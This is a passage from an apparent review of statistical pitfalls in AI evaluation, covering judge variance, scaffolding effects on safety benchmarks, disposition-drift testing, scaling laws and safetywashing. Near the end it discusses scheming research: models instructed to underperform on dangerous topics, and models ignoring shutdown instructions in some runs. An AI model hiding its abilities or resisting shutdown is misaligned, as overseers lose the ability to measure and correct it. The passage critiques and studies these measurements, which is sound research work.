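Adding questions doesn't reduce the error from judges' strictness or from their response to wording, because neither term contains N. These two errors make up 56 percent of the variance, so even an unlimited number of questions would shrink the standard error by only about a quarter. Doubling the number of judges would shrink it by about a fifth, if the new judges differed from one another as much as the first three.

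In the safety study and a similar one on political ideology, the usual standard error was 53 to 70 percent smaller than one that counted all these sources. Adding data can make the usual error bars more misleading, because they narrow around the result of one particular setup. When Messing sampled 2,000 contests from Chatbot Arena and scored them with one judge and one wording, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78 percent of the time.

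Three judges are too few to measure precisely how much judges differ. When Messing left out one judge at a time, the share of the three judge-related terms ranged from 68 to 83 percent. MLCommons, which paid Messing's salary for the work, has since replaced the group of judges used in the benchmark's first version with a single evaluator of its own.

The 43.8 percent also applies to a single model's score, not to the gap between two models. If the same judge scores both models, its strictness lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the gap, unless it is stricter with one model's style than with the other's. Messing's calculation has no separate term for this difference in strictness, so it doesn't show how much of a gap the judge might have caused.

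### The same models under different test conditions

Developers usually run safety benchmarks on a bare model, but many customers use the model inside a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether the scores carry over to scaffolded use. The study ran the February 2026 versions of six models on four benchmarks. BBQ measures social bias, TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench measures whether it refuses the right requests. The fourth benchmark measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's opinion, whatever it is.

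Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. With ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise. Map-reduce splits a question into sub-tasks, which the model answers separately before combining the results. After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored answers.

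Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and most of the design, and published a list of departures from the plan. These include adding a sixth AI model, using a different statistical model for the main analysis, and using a new set of sycophancy questions because the original ones turned out to test factual knowledge.

The table shows how each scaffold changed the share of safe answers, in percentage points.

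| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | No data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| All models | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

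ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the overall score by 0.8 points. Both declines were statistically significant, but both also passed an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to be considered unimportant. Gringras had set that limit at 2 points in either direction, and a difference passes only if its 90 percent interval lies entirely within the limit. The interval for ReAct ran from −1.19 to −0.30, so its effect on this mix of models and questions is probably not zero but very likely smaller than 2 points.

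Statistical significance alone would have been a poor guide to either effect, because neither decline remained significant when Gringras left out Claude Opus 4.6. Equivalence tests have limits too, because an average can stay within the margin while individual results fall outside it. With the multi-agent scaffold, Llama 4 improved by 3.8 points while GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 each lost 3.9. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the equivalence test on their own. On sycophancy, map-reduce left the average almost unchanged although Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, so the average would have been almost no use to someone deploying either model.

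Even the large overall decline under map-reduce doesn't clearly show that the models became less safe. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and when map-reduce split up a question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the models answered the sub-tasks without knowing the choices. On 200 questions, restoring the options recovered 40 to 91 percent of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

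### Question format, scoring rules and other choices

Because the options were missing, Gringras ran a smaller experiment on question format. Five models answered 220 questions both with and without answer options.

| Benchmark | With options | Without options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
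| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Models scored about 5 to 20 points higher on safety without answer options, but lower on MMLU, which measures ability. The format also changed the ranking on the sycophancy questions, where GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher than Opus with options and 15 points lower without them.

These differences can't be attributed to format alone, because the scoring changed too. A program recorded the chosen option in one version, and a judge model scored the free answers in the other. The experiment was also exploratory and included only 70 sycophancy questions, although Gringras fixed its design before collecting the data. Still, a developer could defend either version of the test, and a gap of 1 or 2 points in one version is weak evidence of which model would lead in the other.

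The scoring rule for refusals mattered as much. An earlier version of the study departed from the preregistered plan by using a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. Gringras later returned to the judge model specified in the plan and compared the two methods on five exploratory findings, four of which changed. A 28.6-point fall in one measure of agreement vanished, and a 14.2-point decline for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6. The estimated rate at which sub-tasks leaked information dropped from 39.3 to 4.4 percent, and a proposed division of the models into three types became less clear. Only the finding that map-reduce reduced unnecessary refusals stayed much the same. Preregistration helped here because the plan specified the scoring method as well as the statistical test, which made the departure easy to see.

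Gringras also listed 29 researcher degrees of freedom. The main specification curve varied only three of them, in 18 combinations, and a wider exploratory curve varied nine, in 384. Map-reduce lowered measured safety in all 18 analyses in the main curve and in 249 of the 256 analyses in the wider curve that included it. The multi-agent effect was far less stable. The main analysis showed a significant decline of less than 1 point, but 74 percent of the analyses in the wider curve showed a significant improvement, so the direction of the effect depended on choices that few readers would notice.

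The study has considerable limitations. Its scaffolds are simpler than commercial ones, it covers only six large chat models, and its benchmarks measure bias, sycophancy and similar behaviors, not dangerous capabilities or deliberate deception. Gringras also built the testing software largely with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Without Opus, the decline under map-reduce was still 5.6 points, compared with 7.3 for all six models, but Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built using another model.

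The study also does not support combining the four benchmarks into one safety score. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to show whether the score would be useless or very good.

### Testing a model against itself

Evaluators can learn how much scores vary by chance from a comparison in which the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses such a comparison as the first step in checking whether an update has changed a model's dispositions, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

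1. The evaluator writes questions about one disposition, each in several wordings. Kaplan used 30 questions in six wordings to test self-interest, which here means seeking more resources or access than a task needs.
2. Every version of the model answers everything twice. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how large a difference can arise when nothing has changed.
3. The evaluator deliberately changes the model by a known amount, to confirm that the test detects a real change.
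4. Each comparison between versions comes with the smallest change that the test would detect 80 percent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.
5. If the test finds no change, the evaluator reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 percent interval, which shows how large a change could have gone unnoticed.

Kaplan tried the method on two small open models, training them on medical advice and varying how much of it was subtly harmful. Across 40 versions and settings, the two sets of answers about self-interest typically differed by about 3 points. Two of the 40 differences were statistically significant, as one would expect from chance alone. An evaluator who found a 3-point decline after a model was updated would therefore have no reason to attribute it to the update.

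The smallest detectable change in self-interest was about 3 points for a model that gave the safe answer 95 percent of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models with more varied answers. On a separate set of 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. Much of the research on models that become broadly misaligned after narrow training reports rates below 1 percent. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing 0.4 percent from 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent replies per model. In Kaplan's data, answers to different wordings of the same question were similar, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

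An equivalence margin is most convincing if the evaluator fixes it beforehand, since anyone can choose a margin wide enough to fit a result they already have. Kaplan's earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) set its margin in advance to test changes that make models cheaper to run. It counted a version as equivalent to the original only if the 90 percent interval for the difference lay within 0.3 rating points of zero, a margin smaller than any effect the judge had called noticeable in pilot tests. The later study uses 5 percentage points and 0.3 rating points as reference values, but Kaplan says neither was fixed before the measurements. Readers can still apply their own margin because the study reports the ranges.

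Kaplan had the same judge score the same replies twice, which measures only how consistent the judge is with itself, while Messing compared different judges. Kaplan's finding that the judge contributed only 2 to 16 percent of the variability in its comparisons therefore need not contradict Messing. Kaplan argues that a judge's constant biases cancel when it scores a model before and after a change. This is more plausible for two versions of one model than for models from different companies, whose styles may affect the judge differently.

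A finding of no change also applies only to the settings tested. One model was trained on advice that was 75 percent harmful. Its self-interest score was within 3 points of a version trained only on correct advice when step-by-step reasoning was switched on, but 30 points lower when it was switched off. The 3-point range also doesn't include differences between servers, which shifted the unmodified model's score by up to about 3 points.

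### What published safety gaps can support

Developers report many small safety differences in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The error bars in these cards can be too narrow. According to Messing, OpenAI calculates them by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, and warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Error bars based only on repeated attempts leave out the noise from the choice of problems.

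*AIR-BENCH Live* tested fourteen models on 2,680 prompts each. A single judge model scored each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for full compliance. The tables report average scores without confidence intervals, but a reader can work out rough ones from the averages.

Kimi K2 scored 0.58 and GPT-4o scored 0.57. If all the prompts were independent, the margin of error on this gap would be at most about 0.026. But the prompts come in 335 groups of eight, which include translations and versions with an added appeal to authority. If each group counts as a single request, the margin could be as large as 0.075. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would narrow the margin, but the published averages don't allow that. The averages alone are no good reason to call Kimi K2 safer.

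Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.64. The gap of 0.08 is larger than even the pessimistic margin of about 0.07, which supports the claim that Grok refuses more of these requests, at least as this judge scores them.

In a third comparison, most models scored lower on the new English prompts than on the 2024 ones, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.90 to 0.91 and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.61 to 0.64. The error on the new prompts alone could be about 0.02 for Haiku and 0.035 for Llama, so both increases could easily be noise.

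GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, but only because a moderation system blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores are good evidence about the filtered service, which probably fails on less than about 0.1 percent of such prompts, if the prompts are independent. They provide no evidence about how either model would behave without the filter, or which is safer.

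### Small rates at large scale

One reply is that tiny differences matter when millions of people use a model. Gringras converts each effect into the number of queries that would produce one additional unsafe answer, which is 133 and 119 for the two scaffolds that passed the equivalence test. A million similar queries would produce about 8,000 more unsafe answers with either scaffold, and a decline of 2 points, the limit of the equivalence margin, would produce 20,000. Whether 2 points is negligible depends on how many people use the system and what happens when it fails.

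That is a good reason to choose a narrower margin, but it doesn't make an imprecise estimate more reliable. The conversion also assumes that real queries resemble the benchmark. If only one in 10,000 does, a billion queries include 100,000 that resemble it, and a model that fails 0.7 percent of those instead of 0.5 percent fails 200 more times. Gringras's benchmarks also count some minor errors as unsafe, such as a wrong answer to a trick question.

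Missing a real decline in safety also does harm, and ordinary significance tests do little to prevent it. With 1,000 prompts per model, a test would miss a rise in the failure rate from 0.5 to 0.7 percent more than nine times in ten, and the developer could truthfully report no significant change. Kaplan suggests higher power, meaning a greater chance of detecting a real difference, when a miss would do more harm than a false alarm. In this example, raising power from 80 to 95 percent would increase the number of prompts needed per model from 23,400 to about 39,000.

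Evaluators could also put the burden of proof on the developer by using only one side of the equivalence test. The developer would then have to show that the new model's failure rate is less than, say, 0.2 percentage points above the old one's. If both models fail 0.5 percent of the time, testing each on about 15,000 prompts would give an 80 percent chance of showing this at the 5 percent level. A developer who tests too few prompts would fail to show that the new model is safe enough, whereas under an ordinary significance test the same developer could report that nothing had changed.

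## Whether any theory predicts AI evaluation results in advance

Evaluators could trust small gaps between models' scores much more if a theory had predicted them. Such a theory would have to specify which of two models will score higher, on which tasks, by how much and why. For instance, a developer might predict that a model trained on extra code will beat its predecessor by 4 points on programming tests and by at most 1 point on history questions. If the new model gained 4 points on both, the result would count against the developer's explanation, even though the programming score matched the prediction. Nobody has a general theory of this kind, but researchers have worked on parts of one.

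### From training loss to benchmark scores

Scaling laws are equations that researchers fit to small training runs in order to predict the results of larger ones. They usually predict the training loss, which measures how badly a model guesses the next piece of text. The best-known, the Chinchilla law, has the form

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other quantities from their data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different equation and tests it on 112 expensive training runs after fitting it only to cheaper ones. Its average error was 0.60 percent, compared with about 2.3 percent for the Chinchilla law. By Meehl's standard this is a demanding test, because the equation gives a number that could easily have been wrong.

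Benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. On some tasks, models improve suddenly at a certain size, and on others they get worse as they grow.

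The forecasts are better under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they were trained on the same data. Models from different companies rarely are. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that developers also train models further after pretraining, which can change scores substantially without changing the amount of computing power used in pretraining.

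*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports some of the smallest errors. Its forecasting model uses the loss and benchmark scores from early in a training run to predict the rest. Over 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, 44 percent less than those of the usual equations. But the gaps that developers report between models are often no larger than that. If the errors for two models were independent and normally distributed, a model predicted to lead by 1 point would actually lead only about 61 percent of the time, and one predicted to lead by 5 points about 92 percent of the time.

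Some tasks are also more predictable than others. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), earlier work by Owen could predict the average score on a large collection of tasks but not the scores on individual tasks. *Signal and Noise* (2025) used small models to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters on 30 tasks, and found some individual tasks easier to predict than averages. Forecasts were worse for tasks on which the large model's score fluctuated near the end of training, since noise in a score limits how accurately it can be predicted.

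On the hardest benchmarks, small models may score zero, which leaves no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how to get around this by giving models hints, measuring how accuracy depends on computing power and the amount of help, and calculating what a larger model would score without hints. Like most such work, it predicts the scores of larger models in a family from those of smaller ones. It doesn't predict which company's next model will be better at law, and a fitted equation doesn't explain why a model improves.

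### Summarising many scores with one ability

Other researchers start from the benchmark scores and ask whether a few underlying abilities could account for them. They often use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar method to whole benchmarks. Their equation is

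expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If C equals D, the model should score 50 percent. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains, the index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

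Ho and his co-authors fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. The researchers had already used these scores to estimate the capabilities and difficulties, so the figure measures how well one number summarises known results, not how well it predicts new ones.

They came closer to a real prediction with METR's time horizons, which they had not used to estimate capability. They worked out the relationship between capability and time horizon from about 60 percent of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks. But they chose the 60 percent at random rather than by date, and every model had already taken other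 tests, so they were predicting time horizons from existing models' other results rather than the performance of models that didn't exist yet.

They also forecast that if the best models keep improving at the same rate, their capability will reach about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. This corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Nobody can check the forecast yet, and it covers the best models as a group, so it gives no reason to expect a small lead for any particular one.

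*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether several abilities predict benchmark scores better than one. Zhu used a public leaderboard's scores for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or tasks that require tools. Zhu left out each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. Using three abilities instead of one reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always guessing the average score would give an error of about 1.

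That small advantage appeared with linear prediction methods, which worked best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. The three abilities also departed from the plan, since the rule Zhu had fixed beforehand gave only one. Zhu also predicted in the plan that adjusting for release date would reduce the main ability's share of the variation by at least 15 points. The reduction was 14.9 points, and Zhu reported that the prediction had failed.

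Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined individual answers from 53 models. They hid a fifth of the answers and predicted which were correct, assuming that each model had either one ability across a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each benchmark. For pairs that combined a knowledge test with a reasoning test, assuming separate abilities raised the probability of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one by only about 1 percentage point. These tests therefore barely distinguish reasoning from knowledge, although developers report them separately.

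Ability models can therefore predict results that researchers have held back, at least for AI models that have already answered similar questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses an ability model to choose the most informative questions for each AI, which cuts the number needed roughly a hundredfold on some benchmarks. But the prediction comes from the AI's other answers and doesn't explain how the AI acquired the ability.

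### General ability as a crud factor

Because general ability affects nearly every score, it resembles Meehl's crud factor. A better model usually improves a little on almost everything. By Ho's equation, with α set to 1, a rise in capability of 0.14, the estimated difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, would produce these gains:

| Old score | Expected new score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
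| 50% | 53.5% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 82.1% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 95.6% | 0.6 |

Suppose a developer adds legal documents to a model's training, and its score on a law exam rises from 80 to 82 percent. If the model's general capability also rose by 0.14, the higher score is not evidence that the documents helped. The gain may be real and may recur on a new exam, but the same model would probably have gained about as much on a chemistry exam.

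In one respect this is worse than the problem Meehl described. In his urn example, a worthless theory predicts the direction of a difference correctly half the time. On the leaderboard Zhu studied, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a model that beats another on one benchmark will also beat it on a second about 80 percent of the time. Someone who predicts that the generally better model will win will therefore usually be right, even if their explanation is worthless. If a theory has an even chance of being true, and always gets the direction right when it is, a correct prediction raises its probability only to 56 percent, compared with 67 percent in Meehl's case.

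AI researchers can estimate a model's general ability and subtract its effect, which the psychologists Meehl wrote about mostly could not do for their subjects. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude models did better than Ho and his co-authors predicted, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The researchers call this weak evidence that the two companies had optimised their models for different things. But the predicted score has its own error, so a specific improvement is harder to detect than a general one.

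A developer can also run an experiment by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one gets the legal documents, and testing both on law and several unrelated subjects. If that copy scores higher only on law, general ability is no longer a good explanation. Outsiders who compare finished models from different companies can't run this experiment.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

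In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks have the same problem. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on the pattern that explained about 70 percent of the variation across ordinary benchmarks. They then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score, after arranging the safety results so that higher meant safer.

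| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information to answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval (equal treatment in decisions) | 0.33 |
| BBQ, questions without enough information | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI (behaviour in text adventure games) | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |

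Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. By their figures, any more capable model would be expected to score slightly higher on TruthfulQA. More capable models tended to do worse on the sycophancy test, so a small rise there is more interesting.

These correlations are rough estimates. Even if the 26 models were independent, with a measured correlation of 0.33 the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The models also ranged from very weak to fairly strong, which makes the correlations larger than they would be among leading models of similar ability. A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something that matters for safety, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But Ren and colleagues showed that it is hard to use such a benchmark to distinguish safety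 work from general progress.

Later research supports part of their argument. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own category. BBQ accuracy, which commercial developers often report as their only measure of bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly.

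They also found that the scoring method was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than their stated subject, especially when a judge model gave the scores. If a model improves on three safety tests that all use a judge model, it may have become safer, or it may have adopted a style that judge models prefer.

Other safety tests measure something distinct from capability. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 134 models on eight benchmarks. One underlying trait could not explain the results, but three fitted well, and one of these was how strict a model is about refusing. A model that has only become stricter should therefore gain on tests with harmful requests and lose on tests with harmless ones, which evaluators can check.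 So a small gain on tests with harmful requests is poor evidence that a model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared tests for AI agents and found an apparent trade-off that disappeared when they included more models. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records of agents' behaviour seemed less safe when given harmful tasks themselves, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Using thousands of test questions did not prevent this, because the reliability of a claim about how two traits vary between models depends mainly on the number of models.

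### Benchmarks and experiments without a clear target

To predict a result on "reasoning" or "safety", a theory has to define the term, and the benchmark has to measure it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. It found that 78 percent of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only about 53 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

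The choice of questions can limit what a score predicts even if every answer is marked correctly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so the score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers for the review had moderate agreement, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their disagreement is unlikely to account for such widespread shortcomings, but it makes the exact percentages uncertain.

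The same problem is more serious in research on AI scheming, where a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but had not specified what would count as language. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

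Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming studies rely on anecdotes, lack hypotheses and control conditions, have weak theories and overstate their results. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and the models did. The researchers warned that AI systems might hide their abilities, but the result could equally show that models follow instructions. In other studies, a model has to choose between completing a task and shutting down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a harmless conflict, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and also that another is better.

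A control condition matters most when the effect is small. If a model ignores an instruction to shut down in 7 percent of runs, and an equally inconvenient but harmless instruction in 6 percent, only the difference of 1 percentage point suggests anything specific to shutdown. Without the control, the whole 7 percent would look like resistance. An evaluator would need about 9,500 runs of each kind to detect the difference with 80 percent power.

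Summerfield and colleagues, writing about research available in mid-2025, don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future models, and they say that not every criticism applies to every study. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that many experiments are unrealistic and lack hypotheses, but says the research still appears to point to worrying behaviour. It looks for incidents in real use instead, which addresses the complaint about contrived scenarios. But collected incidents don't show how often a behaviour occurs without a count of the times it could have occurred.

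A single well-documented case can be enough to show that a model is capable of deception. But to show that one model deceives slightly more often than another, an evaluator needs a fixed definition of deception, a suitable control and many runs, whether or not a theory predicted the difference.

### When a decision doesn't need a theory

Many people run evaluations to make decisions rather than to explain anything. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that developers and regulators use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, while businesses use them to decide whether it can do a particular job. A replicated difference on the relevant task is arguably enough for such decisions. Meehl made a similar exception for a test that predicts suicide without explaining it.

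Suppose a company wants a model to read invoices. It tests two models on 2,000 of its own invoices, and one makes 80 errors while the other makes 60. Testing them on another 2,000 invoices gives almost the same result. If the company handles 100,000 invoices a month, choosing the second model should prevent about 1,000 errors a month. The company doesn't need to know whether the model is better because of its training data or its general ability.

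The company may not need statistical significance. If the two models cost the same and it has to choose one, it should choose the one with fewer errors, however small the lead. A lead of one standard error points to the better model up to 84 percent of the time, depending on how large such differences usually are. That would be poor grounds for publishing a claim, but it is better than choosing at random. Significance matters more if changing models is expensive or a mistake could do serious harm.

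This defence works only if the test closely resembles the use. Wang and colleagues asked whether a developer could rely on a single safety benchmark to choose a model for an agent. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, the safest of 18 models was Llama 3.1 8B. But it recognised only 4 percent of harmless records as harmless, and was among the worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its data. It was also a small model, and may have ranked safest because it failed at harmful tasks rather than refusing them, a difference AgentHarm's score doesn't capture.

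Anyone who applies a score to a different task needs a reason to think the difference will carry over, such as a theory or a record of how well similar scores have carried over before. The company can get such a record by testing more invoices. A regulator may want to know whether a future model will help someone build a weapon, or deceive its developers when it has a real opportunity. Those events can't be repeated a few thousand times, so the evaluator has to rely on substitute tests. A small difference on a substitute test is useful only if there is good evidence that it predicts the real outcome.
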